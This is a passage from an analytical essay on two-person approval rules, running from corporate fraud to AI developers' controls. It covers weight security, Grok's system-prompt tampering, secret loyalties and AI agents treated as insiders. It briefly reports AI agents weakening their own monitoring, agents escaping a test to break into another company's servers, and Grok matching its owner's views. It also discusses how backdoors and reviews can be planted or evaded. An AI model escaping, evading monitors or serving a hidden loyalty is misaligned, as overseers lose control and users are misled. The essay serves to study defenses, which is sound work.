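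The IAASB also advises auditors that managers can give useful answers about fraud by employees but are unlikely to do so about their own fraud. Auditors may learn more from in-house lawyers, whoever handles complaints, or employees who record unusual transactions, as Vinson and Normand did. Auditors who suspect managers of fraud must normally tell the board or whoever else oversees the managers.

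A check on employees can leave the leader unchecked, most clearly in small companies. The IAASB notes that when one person dominates a small business, requiring that person to authorize everything can make up for weak controls and reduce the risk of fraud by employees. But the same arrangement makes it easier for that person to override controls. ASIS International's *Beyond Bankman-Fried* (2024) also attributes the high cost of executives' frauds to their ability to override controls.

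### Losses by rank and by number of perpetrators

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. The ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
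| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 |

Frauds by owners and executives cost more than nine times as much as frauds by employees. The gap was wider in banking and financial services, at $1.4 million against $64,000. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months before detection, against eight months for employees. Owners and executives also received lighter punishment when caught. Organizations dismissed 52% of them, compared with 75% of employees, and 12% received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of employees.

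These figures come from a survey of fraud investigators, not a random sample of frauds. ACFE asked each investigator to describe only the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, which pushes the losses up. The investigation had to be complete and the culprit reasonably certain, so undetected frauds are missing, and these may include many of the best-protected schemes run by executives. ACFE could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. About 43% of the cases whose region is known came from the United States and Canada.

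The comparison between ranks also mixes the effect of authority with the effect of access. An executive can reach more money than a clerk and might steal more even under equally strict controls. Falsified accounts distort the comparison too, because ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss, even though nobody pockets that amount. Such cases made up 6% of the sample, but 20% of the cases that began in executive or upper management. The ninefold gap is therefore weak evidence of how much damage override does, although access alone does not easily explain why executives' frauds last longer and are punished more lightly.

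Investigators named the override of an existing control as the main weakness in 19% of cases, and the share was about a fifth at every rank, from employee to executive. Employees evidently bypass controls too, perhaps by using a colleague's password or persuading a busy supervisor to sign. The most common weakness was a lack of necessary controls, which investigators named in a third of cases.

The survey lends some support to compulsory leave. Only 27% of the organizations required leave or job rotation. Their median loss was $65,000, against $128,000 at the others, and they detected frauds in eight months rather than 12. But organizations with such a policy are probably more careful in other ways, and the survey leaves out those where the policy deterred fraud altogether, so the difference could be larger or smaller than the policy's effect.

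### Whether controls are useless against collusion

Sridhar Ramamoorti, an accounting professor at Kennesaw State University, told a banking conference in New York that internal controls such as segregation of duties are useless once people collude, according to *OpRisk North America*. If the person who enters a payment and the person who releases it are working together, requiring both of them won't stop a fraudulent payment. The rule may even help them, because an auditor will see two signatures and conclude that the control worked. The PCAOB warns that several people giving the same false explanation can persuade even an auditor who has done everything properly.

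ACFE's figures are consistent with this view. Almost half of the cases involved more than one person, and losses rose with the number of people. ACFE suggests that groups are better able to get around controls, but the causation could also run the other way, because a large and complicated fraud may need more people. Not all the accomplices were approvers. Suppliers made up 29% of them and customers 11%, and these outsiders might, for example, pay a bribe to win a contract, which a second signature inside the company is not designed to detect.

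Checkers can appear to be colluding when they have only failed to check. Engdahl (2014), in *Ensuring regulatory compliance in banking and finance through effective controls*, discusses crimes in Swedish banking and finance in which employees neglected to review their colleagues' work out of gullibility, loyalty or dependence. Such a checker gains nothing from the crime and might have stopped it if properly independent. Engdahl argues that checkers need relative autonomy from the people they check. Kerviel's controllers also belong in this group. Better procedures could have helped them, but would not help a controller who was taking a share of the money.

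In reply to Ramamoorti, a control can be useful even if people can get around it. A thief who needs a colleague's help takes a risk by asking for it, and then probably has to share the proceeds and trust the colleague to keep quiet for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows about a fraud has a 5% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it within two years is 81% if two people know and 60% if five know. In ACFE's survey, tips led to the detection of 43% of frauds, far more than any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

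A leader can make people afraid to report. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's yearly chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, the chance that five people all stay silent for two years rises to about 90%. This is closer to what happened at WorldCom, where the accountants who made the entries kept the secret for more than a year and a half and became witnesses only after Cooper had found the transfers. Wang, Singh and Ellison also testified only after FTX had failed. Their testimony and that of the WorldCom accountants helped to convict Bankman-Fried and Ebbers, which may deter other executives, but it came too late to prevent the losses to investors and customers.

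Controls therefore help considerably against collusion among employees, but they are much weaker when a leader does the recruiting, unless the people involved can report to someone the leader does not control. Cooper was able to go from the chief financial officer to the board's audit committee, and the fraud ended within weeks. The staff who found Alameda's privileges in the code reported them through their manager, and that fraud continued until a journalist obtained the balance sheet.

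## Two-party approval at AI developers, from 2023

AI developers began to publish two-person rules in 2023, borrowing from banks and software companies. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that advanced AI needs "two-party control". Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy their most capable models. Nobody would have permanent access to these systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought that even small laboratories could do this, and suggested that governments require good security from the AI companies they buy from.

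### What an insider could steal or change

Model weights are the obvious target for a thief because someone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

An insider might prefer to change a model. Altering the training data or code that shape its behavior can affect everyone who later uses it. A deployed model also has a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Editing the prompt takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. Somebody also has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

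Suppose an employee who wants a chatbot to favor a political candidate writes 250 conversations in which the chatbot praises the candidate, and adds them to a million training examples. The company can require a colleague to approve the addition, but the colleague is unlikely to read a million conversations. A colleague who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250. Anthropic for a time checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its published principles for Claude. It stopped doing this routinely because it found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. There may have been nothing to find, but a sample can also miss a small, deliberate change.

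The company then trains the model. A second person could approve the exact data and code for the run, and the computer could record a digital fingerprint of the files so that a later swap could be detected. Testers then examine the finished model. They are more likely to notice something odd if they did not build it, but they may never ask it about the candidate.

If the model passes testing, engineers copy its weights to the servers that handle public requests. An insider could substitute another version at this point, so the servers should accept only the tested version. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype to check that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

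The employee could avoid all these checks by adding one sentence about the candidate to the system prompt. Careful review of the training data is therefore of little use if one engineer can edit the prompt without a second person's approval.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, two company insiders, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to take part in deciding whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. The Responsible Scaling Officer was a staff member in charge of reducing catastrophic risk. If the two chose to go ahead, they first had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, but the policy did not require either body's consent.

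### Anthropic's control over access to the weights

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) released the first version of that policy, which called for stronger protections as its models became more dangerous. In October 2024, the company also planned to remove permanent, high-level access to the weights and give researchers tools that work without direct access to them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets access to the weights:

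1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A hacker who has stolen a password still lacks the physical key. Requiring such a key would have made the Bangladesh Bank robbery harder. The second person can judge the stated reason for access, and investigators can check it later. Because permission expires, an employee cannot use last month's approval to copy the weights today. Anthropic also expects the system to make monitoring easier, since fewer people have access at any moment.

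The report does not specify who may serve as the second person or whether the employee can choose them, so it is unclear how easily an employee or an executive could find someone willing to approve.

Anthropic also tightened the rules for changing sensitive code, including the code for its security systems. Some changes need additional reviews, every change must carry a cryptographic signature, and designated teams are responsible for the most critical files. A signature makes it harder to submit a change in a colleague's name, though it does not prove that the change is harmless.

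Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. In a hypothetical example, copying one terabyte of weights takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit also slows down two colluding employees, unless they can change it.

These measures were among more than 100 new controls. Anthropic's list of further work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so some of the controls could evidently still be bypassed.

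### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" here refers to an employee's access rather than skill.

Under this definition, anyone who can request access to the weights counts as sophisticated, and employees who make such requests go through two-party control. Anthropic therefore restrains these employees in practice but does not promise that its protections will stop them. If the chief executive can request access, the exclusion covers the chief executive too.

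Anthropic widened the exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. First, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. Second, for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it was worried about the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

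Critics replied that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not published how many people could request access. They also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that cannot stop an employee with access may also struggle to stop criminals using that employee's login, and criminals remained in scope. Two-party control partly answers this objection, because the criminals would still need the physical key and a colleague's approval.

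The timing also led critics to suspect that Anthropic could not meet the earlier wording. There is no public evidence either way. Anthropic's argument about weapons advice is reasonable, but its argument about AI research is weaker because a rival company or government could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard, it listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work. It rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research center, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

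### RAND's security levels and other developers' rules

RAND, where Iklé studied accidental nuclear launches in the 1950s, published the most widely used security scale for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
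| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's level 3 both cover theft by organized criminals, but only level 3 covers theft by employees who can get access to the weights. The RAND scale is about theft, so a developer could reach a high level and still let one person rewrite the system prompt. The insiders it covers are also people the company wants to stop. If a chief executive orders staff to hand over the weights, the security team may regard the transfer as authorized.

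The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends level 2 on the RAND scale for models with certain dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a two-person rule under which more than one party must approve access to the storage that holds the company's research model weights. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in a draft framework of February 2025 that it aimed to prevent theft by a motivated attacker not backed by a state.

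These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders cannot easily test them. They also contain much more information about who may copy a model than about who may change its instructions, the weakness that xAI exposed that same month.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found that someone had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

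xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Babuschkin considered this a sign that the system was working, because users could read the prompt. But the check came after the change had reached the public. A rule requiring a second person might have prevented it, provided that the colleague was willing to reject an instruction that protected the company's owner.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. It acknowledged in the same statement, which VentureBeat published in full, that the person had circumvented an existing review process.

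xAI promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reported. It began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock. Newsday noted that xAI had blamed its staff before. The company did not name the employee or explain how that person had avoided the review.

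A journalist asked Grok whether Musk was responsible for the incident, and it replied that the boss would not need to act in secret. Grok had no inside knowledge, so its answer is not evidence of who was responsible, but it does point to a limit of the measures xAI promised. They were meant for employees who changed the prompt without permission, so they did not constrain Musk, who could give permission.

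That summer, Musk repeatedly complained in public about Grok's answers, and xAI changed the prompt. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of parroting the traditional media and promised a fix. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that another new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

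On July 10, Musk apologized for an answer in which Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. "Will fix in the morning," he wrote in a post quoted by Latin Times. Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to the public radio station KRWG (2025).

*The New York Times* measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The comparison is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift, but it does not show who ordered each edit or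 whether a second employee reviewed it.

The best evidence of Musk's involvement is his own July 12 post, quoted by Maginative. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to stop Grok from giving answers he considered too "woke" and from calling itself "MechaHitler".

The second kind had appeared on July 8, when Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI attributed this to a mistake rather than an order. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. If so, a review of the prompt alone would have missed the problem, because the change came through a different part of the system. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked what tests xAI ran before it updated Grok and whether it had followed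 a different process in May.

A review rule could have stopped the employees in February and May. It could also have caught the faulty update in July, if it had covered the code and the reviewer had understood its effect. It would probably not have stopped the changes that Musk wanted. Reviewers at xAI work for Musk's company, and if one refused, Musk would probably ask another. An honest reviewer might also have seen no violation, since a company's owner is normally entitled to decide what its product should be like.

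Publishing the prompts was more useful as a check on Musk, because journalists and users could see the new instructions without his permission. But publication covers only the prompt, so outsiders have no text to read if a leader changes a model through its training. Musk blamed the remaining trouble on the underlying model and promised that the next one would be much better.

Grok could also favor its owner without being instructed to. xAI admitted in July that when someone asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said, to match their views (quoted in Willison 2025). xAI corrected this by editing the prompt, but the behavior had not come from a suspicious edit that a reviewer could have rejected.

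Musk's push to make Grok more popular later affected what xAI was willing to release. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI loosened its limits on sexual material in 2025. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but xAI still built its image editor into X in December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

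Much of this account comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and it does not include an order from Musk to ignore the warnings. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refused illegal requests. But the account suggests that the people who objected could not delay a release. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since alleged in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If a court agrees, the case would be evidence that reviewers at xAI had reason to fear saying no, but not that Musk ordered any particular change.

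### AI systems as reviewers and as insiders

AI can greatly reduce the human work needed for a second review. When Anthropic tightened its rules for sensitive code in 2025, it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and to code that people had already approved. An AI reviewer could also read all one million conversations in the earlier example, while a human colleague could read only a sample.

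However, the reviewer may not be independent of the author. AI models now write some of the code they help to review, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that one change in 50 contains a serious flaw. If an independent reviewer misses 10% of these flaws, one change in 500 is approved with a serious flaw. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code and misses 60%, the figure is one in 83. Using a different company's model would help, although models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

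A company's leadership chooses the model that serves as an AI reviewer, writes its instructions and can switch it off. This control could offset any advantage the reviewer might have over an employee in refusing a chief executive because it does not need a salary or fear dismissal. Staff can also reword a rejected request and submit it again, much as a leader can go from one subordinate to the next. The company could prevent this by sending every refusal to a person whom the requester cannot choose.

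The rules also need to treat AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, as potential insiders. Agents may have accounts, passwords and permission to change code. A program that only counts approvals from two accounts could accept two copies of the same agent, even though whatever led one copy to make a harmful request would probably lead the other to approve it. A developer can avoid this by requiring a human approver, who must understand the request well enough to judge it.

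In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe.

Anthropic plans to watch people and AI agents in the same way. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". The goals include preventing theft and sabotage, and making sure nobody has manipulated model training.

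This plan would cover far more than two-party control, because most development work does not involve requesting the weights. It could connect steps that look harmless separately, such as an unusual set of training examples and a later change to a test. Nobody at Société Générale connected the alerts about Kerviel in this way.

Monitoring usually detects an act after it has begun, whereas two-party control blocks it until someone approves. Detection may come early enough to stop a training run that lasts weeks, but too late to stop a theft that takes an hour. False alarms are another problem. If the system examined 100,000 actions a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the security team would have 100 innocent cases to investigate every day and might start dismissing alerts routinely.

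The records would also need protection from the people they describe. Anthropic could require two people to approve any deletion, as NIST's controls allow. It is harder to guard against an executive who can instruct both approvers or tell the security team to close a case. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the public version does not specify who would receive an alert about a member of the leadership.

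## Whether approval rules can bind the leaders of an AI company, from 2025

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report for the research institute Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. They named senior executives as the most serious insider threat at an AI company. An engineer who wants a powerful model without its safeguards has to get past the company's controls, but a chief executive can demand an unmonitored one and give a respectable reason, such as productivity or legal liability. Employees would find it hard to stop the executive even if they wanted to.

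### Secret loyalties and the executives who could want them

An executive has little reason to steal a model the company already owns, and might gain more by changing whom the model serves. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into an AI model, to serve one person or group. For example, a model that advises government offices might give sound advice on almost everything but slant it whenever the interests of the developer's chief executive are at stake.

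Forethought compares a model with a hidden loyalty to a human spy, but copies of one compromised model could make up a whole workforce. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, so a hidden loyalty could be passed on and eventually reach models that armies use. An army would presumably test a model before relying on it, but the developer might understand hidden loyalties much better than the army's testers.

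In 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to tamper with a model unnoticed, because the deception that people could train into models was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne consider it already feasible to plant simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular cue. They judge that models still lack the abilities needed for a sophisticated loyalty, in which the model works out for itself how to advance someone's interests, but might soon acquire them.

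Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to tamper with a model, followed by insiders. Among insiders, they single out executives for scrutiny. Senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would examine their conduct. However, junior researchers work directly with the training data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's. Two-party control is much better suited to checking junior researchers than executives.

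Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, the blood-testing company Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. These cases are good evidence that concentrated power can defeat a company's controls, but they don't help much in estimating how likely an AI executive is to plant a secret loyalty, which nobody is publicly known to have done.

The law may not deter an executive much either. American law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has tested whether the main law on computer misuse covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

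### Separate teams, code review, fingerprints and refusals

Forethought proposes several controls inside the company. Like any check on a leader, each depends on independent, well-informed people and on rules the leader cannot bypass.

One proposal is to give different human teams control of different stages of development, even after AI can do all the work. For example, one team might prepare the data, another train the model, a third test it and a fourth release it. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said another reason to keep the teams apart is that trainers who can see how the testers will examine a model could prepare it to pass.

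As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40 employees have the necessary skills, that each independently has a 10% chance of going along with a leader's improper request, and that nobody would report the request.

| Arrangement | Chance that the leader finds enough willing people |
|---|---|
| One department of 40, in which any one person can do the whole job | 99% |
| Four teams of ten, with one willing person needed in each | 18% |
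| Four teams, but the leader can move people between them | 58% |

Separation helps considerably, even against a leader who can ask everyone. But a chief executive can normally move staff between teams, and then needs only four willing people among the 40, whatever teams they start in. The company could protect the separation by requiring its board to approve transfers into the testing team.

Forethought also wants several people to review all the code used in developing a model. This increases the number of people who might object, but as at xAI, the reviewers work for the person they may need to refuse. They may also have far too much code to read. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. At the same reading speed, reviewing that took an engineer an hour a day in 2024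 would now take more than 45 hours. AI therefore has to do most of the reading, and the company's leaders control the AI reviewer.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, depends less on anyone's courage. Changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different code. Forethought proposes taking the fingerprint immediately after training, storing copies in several safe places and checking the model against them regularly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defense against someone replacing a finished model with a doctored one, and propose verifying the model at each stage of development.

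If people outside the company hold copies of the fingerprint, the chief executive cannot order them to alter it. These outsiders would still need a trustworthy way to calculate the fingerprint of the model in use. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the model since the fingerprint was taken. If the loyalty entered during training, the fingerprint will match the compromised model. Companies also update their models often, and a leader who can approve an update can have a new fingerprint issued with it.

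The remaining proposal is to train the models to refuse. An AI system that does an engineer's work would decline to help anyone get around security or build a secret loyalty into a model. Because copies of one model tend to respond alike, a leader could not find a willing one by asking many copies, as they might by asking 20 subordinates. Rewording the request might still work.

The leadership also decides what the model will refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers ask for ethical limits on an AI system that will replace senior staff, and managers successfully argue that the limits would hurt productivity. The finished system refuses only illegal requests, and planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

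Companies keep versions of their models with few safeguards for internal use, and researchers routinely retrain models in ways that can weaken their refusals. Forethought suggests that companies could avoid making unrestricted models at all, or require several people's permission to use one. Completely banning models from helping to create secret loyalties in other models would obstruct legitimate research, because people who study how to detect such loyalties need models that have them. Forethought suggests instead that companies log this work and later compare it with the person's official duties, or have the model wait for several people to sign off, with more signatures required for projects that use a lot of computing power. Both alternatives again rely on human approvers who may depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

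### Anthropic's clause on the chief executive

In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that companies prevent even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access from gaining a significantly greater ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, backed by compartmentalization, controls or monitoring that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

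The clause is one of Anthropic's "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which the policy lists separately from the company's own plans. Those plans include the "eyes on everything" monitoring but do not mention the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because less careful rivals could overtake a careful developer that slowed down.

This explanation is more convincing for costly defenses against foreign states than for limits on one executive, which would hardly slow a company down. But the clause also covers the most privileged technical employees, and restricting them could delay a lot of ordinary research.

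Anthropic promises more in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk. Anthropic would judge whether either situation had arisen.

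The clause also applies only once AI is extremely capable. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A company's leaders could automate 90% of its research, and so need far fewer people, without meeting either test. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding measures.

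Under the policy's governance rules, the chief executive still shares most decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the two approve a risk report every three to six months.

| Decision | Who makes or proposes it | Role of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assessment of risk is adequate and development or release may go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both bodies hear of it after approval |
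| The same decision, if it depends heavily on the risk that other developers already create | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both bodies must also approve |
| Changes to the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves, in consultation with the Trust |

A decision to go ahead therefore usually needs two people, the chief executive and a member of staff. The policy does not prevent the chief executive from replacing that staff member. In its review of an earlier 2026 version of the policy, GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, and considered that this change would impose relatively little burden. It would give the decision to people whom the chief executive cannot simply instruct.

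Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. No such rule covers reports about the chief executive. But the board receives quarterly updates on all reports, so it should eventually learn of a complaint about the chief executive even if the managers who received it considered it unfounded.

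### How many willing people a leader still needs

Forethought accepts that rulers throughout history have needed soldiers and officials, whose refusal to follow unethical or illegal orders limited what the rulers could do. Critics of these controls could argue that company leaders already face a similarly strong check, because they cannot do much without their staff. Forethought's central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. An AI company could replace its researchers with systems that obey its leaders, leaving a few executives in control of a vast workforce.

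By late 2026, companies had automated writing code much more than directing research. Anthropic reported in the securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic separately estimated, based on its own models' ratings, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

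A leader who dismissed most of the staff at either company would therefore have found it very hard to develop the next model. But these averages do not show how few people would need to know about one hidden change. About 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes did not need a human to steer or contribute, although people may still have reviewed them. At a company that made 10,000 changes a month, that would be 1,200 changes. The need for staff may also shrink quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% six months later.

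Davidson gave Filan some reasons to think that a secret loyalty would be harder for a company's leader to use than open control of AI would be for a president. A president can publicly demand obedient systems and claim legal authority for them, while a company's leader has to keep the loyalty hidden, perhaps for years. Employees may have better tools than outsiders for examining the model, records of the training data may survive, and somebody could invent a new test and apply it to an old copy of the weights. Davidson thought a leader might not be confident of escaping detection until late in the development of very advanced AI.

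Musk could openly ask for changes to Grok's instructions, but a secret loyalty would lose much of its value as soon as anybody revealed it. Every employee who knew about it would therefore have some power over the leader. If each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it in a year, as in the earlier fraud example, the chance that nobody reports it that year is 90% with two people and 36% with 20.

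Automation helps the leader because fewer people have to know. If obedient AI systems ran three of the four stages in the earlier example, the leader would have to persuade only one team of ten, and the chance of success would rise from 18% to 65%. Forethought's proposal to keep separate human teams in control would prevent this, but only if the teams understood what the AI systems were doing. A person who approves a summary written by an obedient AI may help the leader without being asked to do anything improper.

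### OpenAI's board in 2023 and its safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI's history suggests that a leader who has the staff's support can survive a formal check. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him did not work for the company, and Altman had no power to dismiss them.

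More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had since signed the letter.

The board had the independence that most checks on leaders lack, but it gave the staff little explanation for a decision that put their jobs and a planned sale of their shares at risk. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, so the case is poor evidence that he should have gone. It is still good evidence that a board can have the legal power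 to dismiss a leader and be unable to make the decision last.

The employees could protect Altman by threatening to leave because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI could have done their work, the threat would have had less force, and the outcome would have depended more on whether the board or Altman controlled the computers. Automation would weaken employees whether they were defending a leader or resisting one.

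Individual employees have much less power than 700 acting together. On October 1, 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

Two of the three had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he did it. Balesni believed that the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News'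 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI disputed this. It said that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust but gave no further details. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also responded with an internal memo.

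In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They said they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a press leak. They praised the company's earlier culture, in which staff could disagree openly and consult independent experts. They worried most that their remaining colleagues would have to guess what the company allowed if conduct that was normal one month could lead to sudden dismissal the next.

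The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss employees who mishandle secrets, including those who work on safety, and a rule that protected safety staff unconditionally would protect real offenders too. But if the leadership alone decides whether an objector has broken the rules, other employees cannot easily tell a justified dismissal from a reprisal, and may become more cautious in either case. An independent body that could examine the evidence and reverse a dismissal would help with both problems.

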